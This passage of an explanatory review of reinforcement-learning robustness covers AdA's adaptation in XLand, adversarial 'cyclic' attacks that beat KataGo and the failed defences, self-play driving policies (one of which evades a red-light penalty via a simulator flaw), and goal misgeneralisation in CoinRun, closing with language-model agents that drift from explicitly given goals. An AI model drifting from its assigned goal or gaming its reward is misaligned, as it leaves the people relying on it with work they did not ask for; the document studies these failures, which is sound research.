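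An experiment could settle this by suppressing one behaviour and measuring the loss on held-out tasks. For experimentation, it might go as follows:

1. Count an action as experimenting if the agent picks up an object it has already put down and moves it somewhere else before reaching its goal.
2. Choose training tasks and held-out tasks of similar difficulty, all of which the agent could solve by moving each object once.
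3. Freeze the agent's weights and run it on both sets, with the simulator refusing any second attempt to pick up the same object.
4. As a control, run it again with the simulator refusing the same number of pick-ups at random.

If experimenting helps the agent generalise, blocking it should reduce performance more on held-out tasks than on familiar ones, where the agent already knows what to do. It should also reduce performance more than blocking random pick-ups does. If experimenting is a by-product, these differences should be close to zero. If the agent did equally badly on both sets of tasks, the result would be hard to interpret, because the intervention might have damaged its ability to handle objects at all. Researchers could check the result by training a second agent on the same tasks, with a small penalty for moving an object twice, as a matched comparison.

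Stooke and colleagues report no test of this kind. They removed parts of the training process and of the network, which shows what the agent needed in order to learn but not which behaviours it relied on once trained. The closest earlier case is the Sokoban study in which researchers erased the agent's plans and measured how many more levels it failed.

### Adaptation over repeated trials

DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), deals with tasks that an agent can hardly solve without experimenting. It adds rules to XLand that make objects change when they meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. Some rules create dead ends by destroying objects the agent needs, and the agent may not be told the rules. There are at least 10^40 possible tasks.

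The agent, AdA, gets several trials at each task. The world resets after every trial, but AdA keeps its memory, and its weights stay frozen during testing. Unlike the 2021 agent, it also receives its reward as an input. Training episodes had one to six trials, and AdA learned from the reward in every trial. Its adaptation is emergent in the same limited sense as the robot hand's.

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks. They scored its reward in the last trial relative to the reward of a version fine-tuned on those tasks. With more trials, the score rose on over 80% of tasks. The biggest gain came between one trial and two, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as in training. In one hand-written task, AdA had to create a black cube by finding the right pair of objects, while the wrong pair destroyed what it needed. It tried different combinations in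 the first trials, repeated the successful one more efficiently in later trials, and came close to the fine-tuned version's score by the eighth trial.

The researchers also gave 30 hand-written tasks to 100 people who had practised on 23 others. Over repeated trials, AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs. Some players complained of lag, so comparing absolute scores is less reliable than comparing rates of improvement. AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve. In one, the player had to push two objects together using a third, because touching either of the two destroyed the one touched. Such tasks are extremely rare in XLand's training set, and more trials did not make up for AdA's lack of practice with them.

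AdA also provides some evidence on whether adaptation explains generalisation. A comparison agent trained only on single-trial episodes scored as well as AdA on the first attempt at a new task. Practice at learning across trials therefore did not improve AdA's first attempts, so the two abilities seem to be at least partly separate. Experimentation within a trial could still be a cause of generalisation, because both agents had the opportunity to learn it.

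Other comparisons reduced one ingredient of AdA's training at a time.

| Ingredient | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | An ordinary recurrent network and a Transformer of the same total size | The recurrent network failed to adapt; adding attention recovered most of the difference |
| Length of memory | Between 600 and 4,200 time steps | Longer memory helped, especially over many trials |
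| Curriculum | Tasks drawn at random and tasks selected for the agent's current ability | Random tasks gave much lower scores, both on the first trial and later |
| Number of tasks | 200 million and 25 billion | Fewer tasks gave lower scores, especially with a larger network |
| Complexity of worlds | One empty room and thousands of landscapes | In the empty room, networks beyond a moderate size did worse |

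Each comparison used only one random seed, although the researchers say that results varied little between seeds. The last row is the least certain, because its agents learned from different teachers and faced different tests. Even the smaller set of tasks was enormous, so these results do not show what would happen with a few hundred tasks. The recurrent network trained on the same tasks but did not learn to adapt, so varied training was not sufficient. LocoFormer reports much the same result for a recurrent network trained on its varied set of robots.

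The rules stay the same across an episode's trials, so these scores measure how well AdA learns unfamiliar rules, not how it copes when familiar ones change. A harder test would let AdA learn for five trials which objects to combine, then change the rules without warning. An agent that had learned to check its assumptions would start experimenting again, while one that had learned only to refine its first success might keep repeating a combination that no longer worked.

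### Open-ended training since AdA

Researchers have since looked for better ways to produce and choose training tasks. *PlayTrain* (2026) trains agents on games that a language model writes in JavaScript, and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) designs tasks and levels in pairs. Testing agents on tasks from the same source as their training tasks cannot show how they perform on tasks from elsewhere, however many training tasks there are.

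*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, a training method that keeps a separate collection of difficult environments for each opponent, because an environment that is easy against one opponent may be hard against another. The paper also includes two stricter kinds of test, which use laser-tag levels designed by people and racing tracks based on Formula 1 circuits that the training generator did not make.

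The same thesis describes MADRID, a method that searches for an agent's weaknesses, and applies it to TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. MADRID repeatedly alters the positions of the players and the ball and keeps the situations in which TiZero does worst compared with another policy. It stores these in a grid of 160 areas of the pitch so that it finds many different weaknesses. Some of them involved the offside rule. A search like this can reveal failures that are too rare to affect an average score much.

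### Emergent skills and task generalisation compared

Both OpenAI's agents and the 2021 XLand agent played hide-and-seek, which allows a fairly direct comparison. OpenAI's agents trained only on this game, and competition led them to build shelters. The XLand agent managed with what it had learned in other games. A skill can emerge from a single game if it increases reward there, but task generalisation needs many tasks, because on a small set, a policy that works only for those tasks can earn as much reward as a more general one.

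The two abilities also work across different ranges of conditions. Task generalisation usually extends to whatever the task generator can produce and becomes unreliable beyond it. An emergent skill works wherever the things it depends on stay the same, which can be a narrower or wider range than the generator's. The hiders' shelter building did not carry over to a similar construction task in the same simulator. But objects, gravity and the freezing gadget still worked as they always had for the XLand agent, so it was able to build a ramp in a world that its generator could not have produced. If the gadget had frozen objects for only half a second, the slab would probably have fallen before the agent could use it.

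Task generalisation is easier to predict before testing, at least within the generator's range. If an agent earns reward on a proportion $p$ of $n$ independently drawn tasks, the standard error of that estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 95% of 1,678 combinations of world and game, this is about half a percentage point, so another sample from the same generator should give nearly the same result. Performance is also fairly predictable across networks of different sizes. Bauer and colleagues found that the gap between AdA's score $S$ and the fine-tuned score shrank roughly as a power of the number of Transformer parameters $N$:

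$$1 - S \approx c\,N^{-b}$$

where $c$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. This held only approximately, over sizes from 6 million to 265 million parameters.

Neither formula predicts what happens to an emergent skill when the rules change. Predicting that requires working out what the skill depends on, either by examining the network or by listing what never varied in training. For example, the designers of XLand knew that their generator never produced a place that a player could not escape, so they could have predicted that the agent might walk into the chasm, even though its scores on thousands of ordinary tasks did not reveal the problem.

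## Self-play in Go and in driving

An agent that trains by self-play only meets opponents that behave much as it does, so an opponent with a different style is a change in its environment, even if the rules and the reward stay the same. The racing drone that crashed against an unfamiliar rival had this problem. Two larger projects had contrasting results. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, loses to opponents that amateurs can beat, while a simulated driver trained by self-play copes well with traffic it never met in training. These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers tested KataGo against the most difficult opponent they could produce for it and the driver against fairly ordinary traffic.

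### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network mainly outputs the probability of each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, a search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the search evaluates.

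KataGo trains its network by playing against itself. The network learns to pick the moves that the search ranked highest and to predict who won the game. The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so the network gets better and the next search starts from better guesses.

KataGo's developers wrote its search algorithm, so the search is not emergent in the way the Sokoban agent's planning is. They also trained the network to predict which player will own each point on the board, which is directly related to whether a group of stones will survive. KataGo's strategies for attack and defence are a clearer case of emergence.

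### An opponent trained to beat it

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's weights were frozen, so only the adversary learned from their games. Like KataGo, the adversary searched before each move, but it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query this network on any position without seeing the weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so it began with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

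The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. The table shows the second adversary's results against KataGo without the patch.

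| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helps, much as extra time helped the Sokoban agent, but at 10 million visits KataGo needs over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

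The adversary loses to human amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo, so it did not win by playing Go well. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

A standard measure of this kind of weakness is exploitability, which compares the best result that any opponent could get against a policy π with the result it would get against perfect play:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\alpha}\, u(\alpha,\pi) - v^{*}$$

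Here $u(\alpha,\pi)$ is the average result of opponent α against π, and $v^{*}$ is the opponent's average result when both players play perfectly. If the players take each colour equally often, $v^{*}$ is a win rate of 50%, so if an opponent wins 97% of games, the exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Any particular adversary gives only a lower bound because a better one may exist, so a failed attack does not prove that a program is safe.

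### The positions KataGo misjudged

The second adversary's method is called the cyclic attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, the adversary first forms a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to save it despite many opportunities. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

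Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because a player that finds one wins the game and the network learns from the result. This weakness probably survived because both players used the same network. A player that wrongly considers a ring safe has little reason to attack it, so its opponent rarely loses by making the same mistake. Setting up the attack also requires many otherwise poor moves, which a strong player avoids.

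In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may discourage exploration and lead the network to judge groups by a method that fails on rings. KataGo's developer has proposed that the network judges groups by a local procedure that does not extend to large ones, which would resemble the limited range of the Sokoban agent's search. Nobody has confirmed either explanation.

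### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but such a weak player would normally win no games, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

People were much better at transferring the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone outside the team was running on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. Other players have since reproduced the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo,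 FineArt and Sai.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from constructed positions with a cyclic attack under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, which supports the idea that KataGo had seen too few such positions. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a defended May 2023 network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

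Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second, they alternated over nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search, this program played at the level of top human players.

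Each defended program then faced adversaries it had not trained against. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a post by the research institute FAR.AI about the same work.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
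| Constructed positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a further round of attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence lost to at least one new adversary, though the defences made attacks harder. For example, the separately trained adversary almost never beat the second defence at 4,096 visits. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from capturing one in return.

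The new cyclic attacks differ mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find them all about equally easy to defend against, but a program trained against some of them still lost to others. It evidently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. The vision transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional network was not the cause. Self-play is therefore a likely cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out a limitation of deep learning in general.

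They found that defending against any one attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as the defence over the nine rounds. They suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust, or that training with a population of different players might remove the weakness automatically.

There seems to be no published result from 2025 or 2026 in which a Go program withstands newly trained adversaries. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, from December 2025, still cites the original win rate of over 97%. KataGo's developer added positions from two of the newer attacks to the training in February 2024, so current networks may well beat those adversaries, but that would not establish that they could beat new ones.

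### Average cases and worst cases

It may seem unfair to judge robustness by an opponent that has trained for the sole purpose of finding a weakness. A broken joint or an icy road does not look for the agent's worst mistake. The difference is between two quantities:

$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_{E'\sim D}\left[J(\pi;E')\right], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{E'\in\mathcal{E}} J(\pi;E')$$

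Here $D$ describes how likely each changed environment is, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of allowed environments. If a program always beats 999 of 1,000 equally likely opponents and always loses to the last, its average win rate is 99.9% and its worst-case win rate is 0%.

KataGo was very robust to new opponents by the average-case standard. A typical new opponent with an unusual style would almost certainly have lost to it. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them.

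The main reply to this objection is that people could use the attack too. The weakness must therefore cover a class of positions broad enough for a person to reach reliably, against several programs and without access to their networks, rather than one exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find. However, the first person to use the attack had learned it from the adversary's games, so his success does not show that anyone would have found it by chance.

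KataGo also fails a more lenient test than worst-case robustness. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can induce it to make game-losing blunders that a human would not make. This does not require perfect play, but KataGo fails because it can be led to lose a ring of stones, which people can easily learn to protect. This weakness may matter little for accidental changes, which may never lead to such a position. It matters much more when other agents can learn about it and gain from using it.

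### A driver trained by self-play

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. The training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. A single network controlled all road users, from pedestrians to large trucks. It received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and the shape of the road, not camera images, and its training used no recordings of human drivers.

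Although every road user had the same network, the researchers made their circumstances very different.

| What varied | How |
|---|---|
| Maps | 128 stretched, skewed or mirrored versions of eight synthetic maps |
| Traffic | 1 to 150 road users with random starting points and destinations |
| Bodies | Lengths from 0.8 to 7 metres, with different responses to throttle and steering |
| Driving styles | Random weights on most of the reward terms |
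| Traffic lights | Random timings, with all lights off in 20% of episodes |
| Mistakes | Up to 5% of drivers sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked sharply for no reason |

The reward weights produced both careful and reckless drivers. For a collision at speed $v$, a driver received

$$r_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,|v|)$$

where α was a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, the most reckless driver would lose 1 point and the most careful one 4, while reaching a waypoint earned 1. No driver could see another's weights or destination, so each had to be ready for different kinds of behaviour.

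The other reward terms mostly concerned staying on the road and in lane, driving smoothly and stopping at red lights. The policy also learned to take turns where lanes merge, wait for a gap before turning across traffic, and drive around the block when a three-point turn was impractical, although none of these terms rewarded doing so. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes into one. After 100 million training steps (counting each driver's steps separately), the drivers left their lanes and crashed. Merging appeared at about 5 billion steps and became reliable at 100 billion. These skills are emergent in the same limited sense as the walkers' jumping.

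The policy also changed its route when the researchers blocked the road 156 metres ahead. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe this as long-horizon planning without a planning module. The policy's observations included precomputed distances to the next waypoint along the road network, which helped, but it still had to learn when an obstruction made a longer route worthwhile.

### Results on outside benchmarks

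The researchers tested the frozen policy on three driving simulators that other groups had built. Scores run from 0 to 100. Each competitor had been trained or written specifically for its benchmark.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier result | Were the maps new to the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 | No, it had trained on variants of CARLA maps |
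| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | Yes |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 | Yes |

The nuPlan and Waymax results are better evidence of robustness than the CARLA result, because their maps come from real cities and their observations contain real sensor errors. But the lead on nuPlan is small, and the researchers devised the overall Waymax score themselves. In these tests, the other cars started from recorded positions and then followed a simple formula for keeping their distance, although the abstract describes the policy as driving among human drivers. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed these collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five.

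They also report that the policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. This is a less relevant measure of robustness to change, because every other driver in the test was a copy of the same policy with its settings chosen for safety. The researchers also made conditions easier than in training by removing the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement, restoring ordinary traffic lights and letting the policy make decisions more often.

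### What a smaller version learned

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on much less experience. The better of their two policies scored 96.4 on Waymax but only 17 to 29 on the three sets of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow's had scored 92 to 99. Because the two projects differed in network size, training experience and maps, it is hard to say what caused the gap on CARLA.

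The experiment gives some direct evidence that varied training helps. During training, the researchers randomly strengthened or weakened each vehicle's steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without giving the policy this information. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The paper gives no scores for these policies.

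The cars also learned to give way to each other, although this was not rewarded. In 63 scenarios where two cars would have collided at a junction if neither slowed down, one always gave way. But in 59% of cases it was the car on the main road, which had priority. Hiding the line that marked the side road changed the outcome only once. The cars had learned to avoid each other, but not who should go first. This works when both drivers use the same policy, but a human driver who expects the other car to follow the rules might be in danger. *SPACeR* (2025), a study of how to keep self-play drivers close to human behaviour, warns of the same problem.

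In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both cars stopped, and neither moved again. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other drivers to cooperate. The policy also learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights. In training, it lost reward for crossing the stop line, but the line covered only its own lane, so it sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This skill depends on a flaw in the simulator, as box surfing did.

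### Comparing the Go program and the driver

Gigaflow's training exposed each driver to a wider range of behaviour than ordinary self-play in Go does. KataGo's opponent always had the same aim and much the same judgement, whereas the other drivers in Gigaflow could be careful or reckless, large or small, and occasionally blind to the traffic. But *SHRED* (2026) points out that all of Gigaflow's road users shared one model of movement and one way of generating destinations, and *TerraZero* (2026) notes that all its maps were synthetic.

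The tests of the two systems differed at least as much as their training. If researchers had tested KataGo only against opponents who were not looking for its weaknesses, it would have seemed extremely robust. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not report training an adversary against their driver, so their results do not show whether it has a weakness comparable to the ring. It rarely collided on the benchmarks, which is good evidence that it handles average traffic well but little evidence of how it would handle a driver trying to cause a crash.

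Neither difference has been shown to explain the contrasting results, and there are other differences between the two settings. Go is a zero-sum game, while most drivers share an interest in avoiding collisions. A driving adversary would also need limits, because a car that swerves into another at the last moment can cause a crash that no policy could prevent. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) mentions an approach that could supply such limits, in which a teacher proposes difficult but solvable driving scenes.

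An experiment could separate the effects of training and testing with two versions of the driver, one trained with varied driving styles and one with a single style. Researchers would freeze both and train a new adversary against each, rewarding it only for collisions that a competent driver could have avoided. If both versions did well in ordinary traffic but failed about equally often against their adversaries, the kind of test would matter more than the variety of styles. If the version with varied training failed much less often against its adversary, variety would explain more of the driver's robustness.

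## CoinRun agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal

An agent can keep its skills in a changed environment but use them to pursue a goal its designers did not want. This is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from KataGo's failure when it loses a ring of stones, because KataGo is still playing to win but misjudges the position. The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to collect a coin and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

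### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left, and its only reward comes from a single coin at the far right. The obstacles in between, some of which move, kill the agent on contact.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then froze the policy and tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin, consistently across random seeds.

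The paper charts how often this happened but does not give the rates in its text. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This rate does not show that the agent was looking for the coin, because a simple program that picked at random from three rightward moves got it in 55.50% of levels. The coin often lies on the way. The trained agent was better at staying alive than the program, which could account for the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

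(The other 41% of levels are not all cases of goal misgeneralisation, since the agent sometimes died or got stuck.)

Langosco and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin less often than that, so it may have influenced them a little.

### Why training did not settle the goal

Let $R$ be the reward for getting the coin and $R'$ an imaginary reward for reaching the end of the level. In training, the coin was always at the end, so for every policy π

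$$J_R(\pi;E) = J_{R'}(\pi;E)$$

Training responds only to the rewards the agent receives, so it would have changed the network's weights in the same way if the designers had rewarded reaching the end of the level instead of getting the coin. The obstacles varied widely across the 100,000 training levels, which taught the agents to handle new ones, but the coin was at the end of every level.

The result then depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it brings reward more often than the intended one or relies on simpler features, and running to the right is a simple goal.

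The policy and value network of one agent apparently learned different substitutes for the coin, with the policy learning to go right and the value network learning to expect reward at the end wall. The value network gave much higher estimates of future reward near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the value network's estimate was highest just before the wall.

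These biases are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in similar mazes.

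Their study is the more systematic of the two. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them on one object first and then on another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave every object a score, so that the predicted chance of choosing object A over object B was

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

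The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs held out from fitting. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although training never required them to choose between two rewarded objects. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent's goal in a new environment can thus depend on which goals it trained on earlier and in what order.

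### More keys than chests

In another of the 2021 experiments, the emergent skill is fetching keys. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest, but it gets reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful.

The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there. Its reward was much lower than in training. The agent could still find keys after the change, but it wasted time by collecting so many.

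Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced a similar effect just by running an agent for longer than in training. The agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

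### When more skill means a lower score

A skilled agent with the wrong goal can do worse than a clumsy one. In an invented version of CoinRun, the coin, worth 10 points, has moved to a side platform, and a trap at the end of the level subtracts 10 points. Skilled agents reach the place they are heading for in 90% of levels and clumsy agents in 30%, and both score nothing in the rest.

| Agent | Average score in training | Average score after the change |
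|---|---|---|
| Skilled, heads for the coin | 9 | 9 |
| Clumsy, heads for the coin | 3 | 3 |
| Skilled, heads for the end | 9 | −9 |
| Clumsy, heads for the end | 3 | −3 |

The training scores do not distinguish the first agent from the third. After the change, the third scores lowest because it is good at reaching the trap.

The real CoinRun has no such trap, so an agent with the wrong goal only misses a reward. A skilled agent probably even picks up more coins by accident than a clumsy one. Skill becomes a disadvantage only when pursuing the wrong goal is penalized, as it was for the agent of Bhoopchand and colleagues that kept copying a mistaken expert. Shah and colleagues found that this agent scored far below a random policy, although it received its past rewards as an input and could in principle have detected the mistake. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck,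 which loses much less reward than collecting penalties.

### Scoring the skill and the goal separately

The average return $J(E')$ cannot show whether an agent has lost its skill or is using it for the wrong purpose. In CoinRun, one could calculate two scores from the levels with a moved coin:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{coin} + \text{end only}}{\text{all levels}}, \qquad \text{goal} = \frac{\text{coin}}{\text{coin} + \text{end only}}$$

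Here "coin" is the number of levels in which the agent gets the coin, and "end only" is the number in which it reaches the end without the coin. The second score needs a baseline from an agent that cannot see the coin, since Armstrong and colleagues showed how many coins an agent can pick up by accident. Langosco and colleagues also counted the two kinds of failure separately, but they measured deaths and stuck agents on training levels and missed coins on test levels. Measuring both on the test levels would show more directly how much of the skill survives.

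In other environments it may be less obvious what the agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues therefore propose a formal test of whether the agent was heading for some goal or following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low but the agent's path is more probable if it was pursuing a goal than if it was following a rule. On artificial paths in a grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The method requires a list of possible goals, which is hard to draw up for a complex environment.

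The two scores are not always independent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and plan how to reach them. An agent that is more skilled at judging whether a target is reachable will reject more bad targets, so in these agents an improvement in skill can also reduce goal misgeneralisation.

### Training that separates the goals

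The simplest remedy is to include some levels in which the two goals conflict. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and raising that share reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues also prevented the failure in CoinRun by varying the coin's position.

How much variety an agent needs depends on the environment. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then gradually enlarged the area in which it could appear. The agents kept favouring the corner until the area was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured what share of conflicting levels agents needed in three grid worlds when trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn levels.

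| Environment | Wrong goal | Share of conflicting levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

They also prove that a small share may not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the goals conflict on a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, and training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can lose at most 1 point on each conflicting level and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may stop at this policy. For example, if the goals conflict on 1% of levels, failing all of them lowers the average by at most 0.01. The proof doesn't show how likely this outcome is.

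Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. This shortfall is called regret:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy π on level θ. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. An algorithm that selects levels with high regret therefore finds the conflicting ones without anyone having to identify the wrong goal in advance.

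In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were conflicting. When regret could be calculated exactly, the most flexible method, which also edits levels to create similar ones, did very well in all three environments with as few as one conflicting level in 100,000. Calculating regret exactly required a program that could already solve each level. When the method instead estimated regret from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, probably because the agent rarely achieved a high return there by chance, so the estimates were misleading.

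The method also assumes that the designers can generate conflicting levels and reward the right behaviour in them. It would have no errors to correct if the simulator could only put the cheese in the corner.

Armstrong and colleagues try to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their algorithm, ACE, uses unrewarded images from levels with a moved coin to produce two interpretations of what the reward was for. An agent that pursued the average of both got the coin in 65.42% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. When a person chose the correct interpretation, the figure was 71.70%. The agent given the correct interpretation trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, so its result shows adaptation rather than the robustness of a fixed policy. These results are hard to check because ACE is proprietary.

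Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. But such a system could ask for help too often to be useful.

### Whether this is just ordinary failure

Goal misgeneralisation is arguably a new name for an old problem, in which a network relies on a feature that happened to predict success in training. Shah and colleagues largely agree, since they classify it as one kind of robustness failure and compare it to the false correlations that image classifiers learn. They also do not claim that the agent represents a goal internally, and "heading for the end" may be no more than a habit of moving right.

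The separate name is still useful because the two failures need different remedies. Training on more varied obstacles should help an agent that dies because it cannot jump over a new kind of obstacle. It would not help an agent that jumps perfectly but ignores the coin, and it could lower that agent's score in an environment with traps.

### Language models

Shah and colleagues found a similar effect to the one in CoinRun in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. When the sum had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, the model still asked a question, such as what 6 was. The examples were consistent with both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first". Unlike the CoinRun agents, Gopher learned this behaviour from examples in its prompt, without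 any reinforcement learning.

*Technical Report* (2025) evaluates a related problem, goal drift, in which a language-model agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. All the agents tested drifted under pressure from a competing goal, and they drifted more after working longer towards an intermediate goal. More capable models generally drifted less. Unlike the CoinRun agents, which had only a reward that fitted two goals equally well, these agents were told their goal explicitly and still departed from it.

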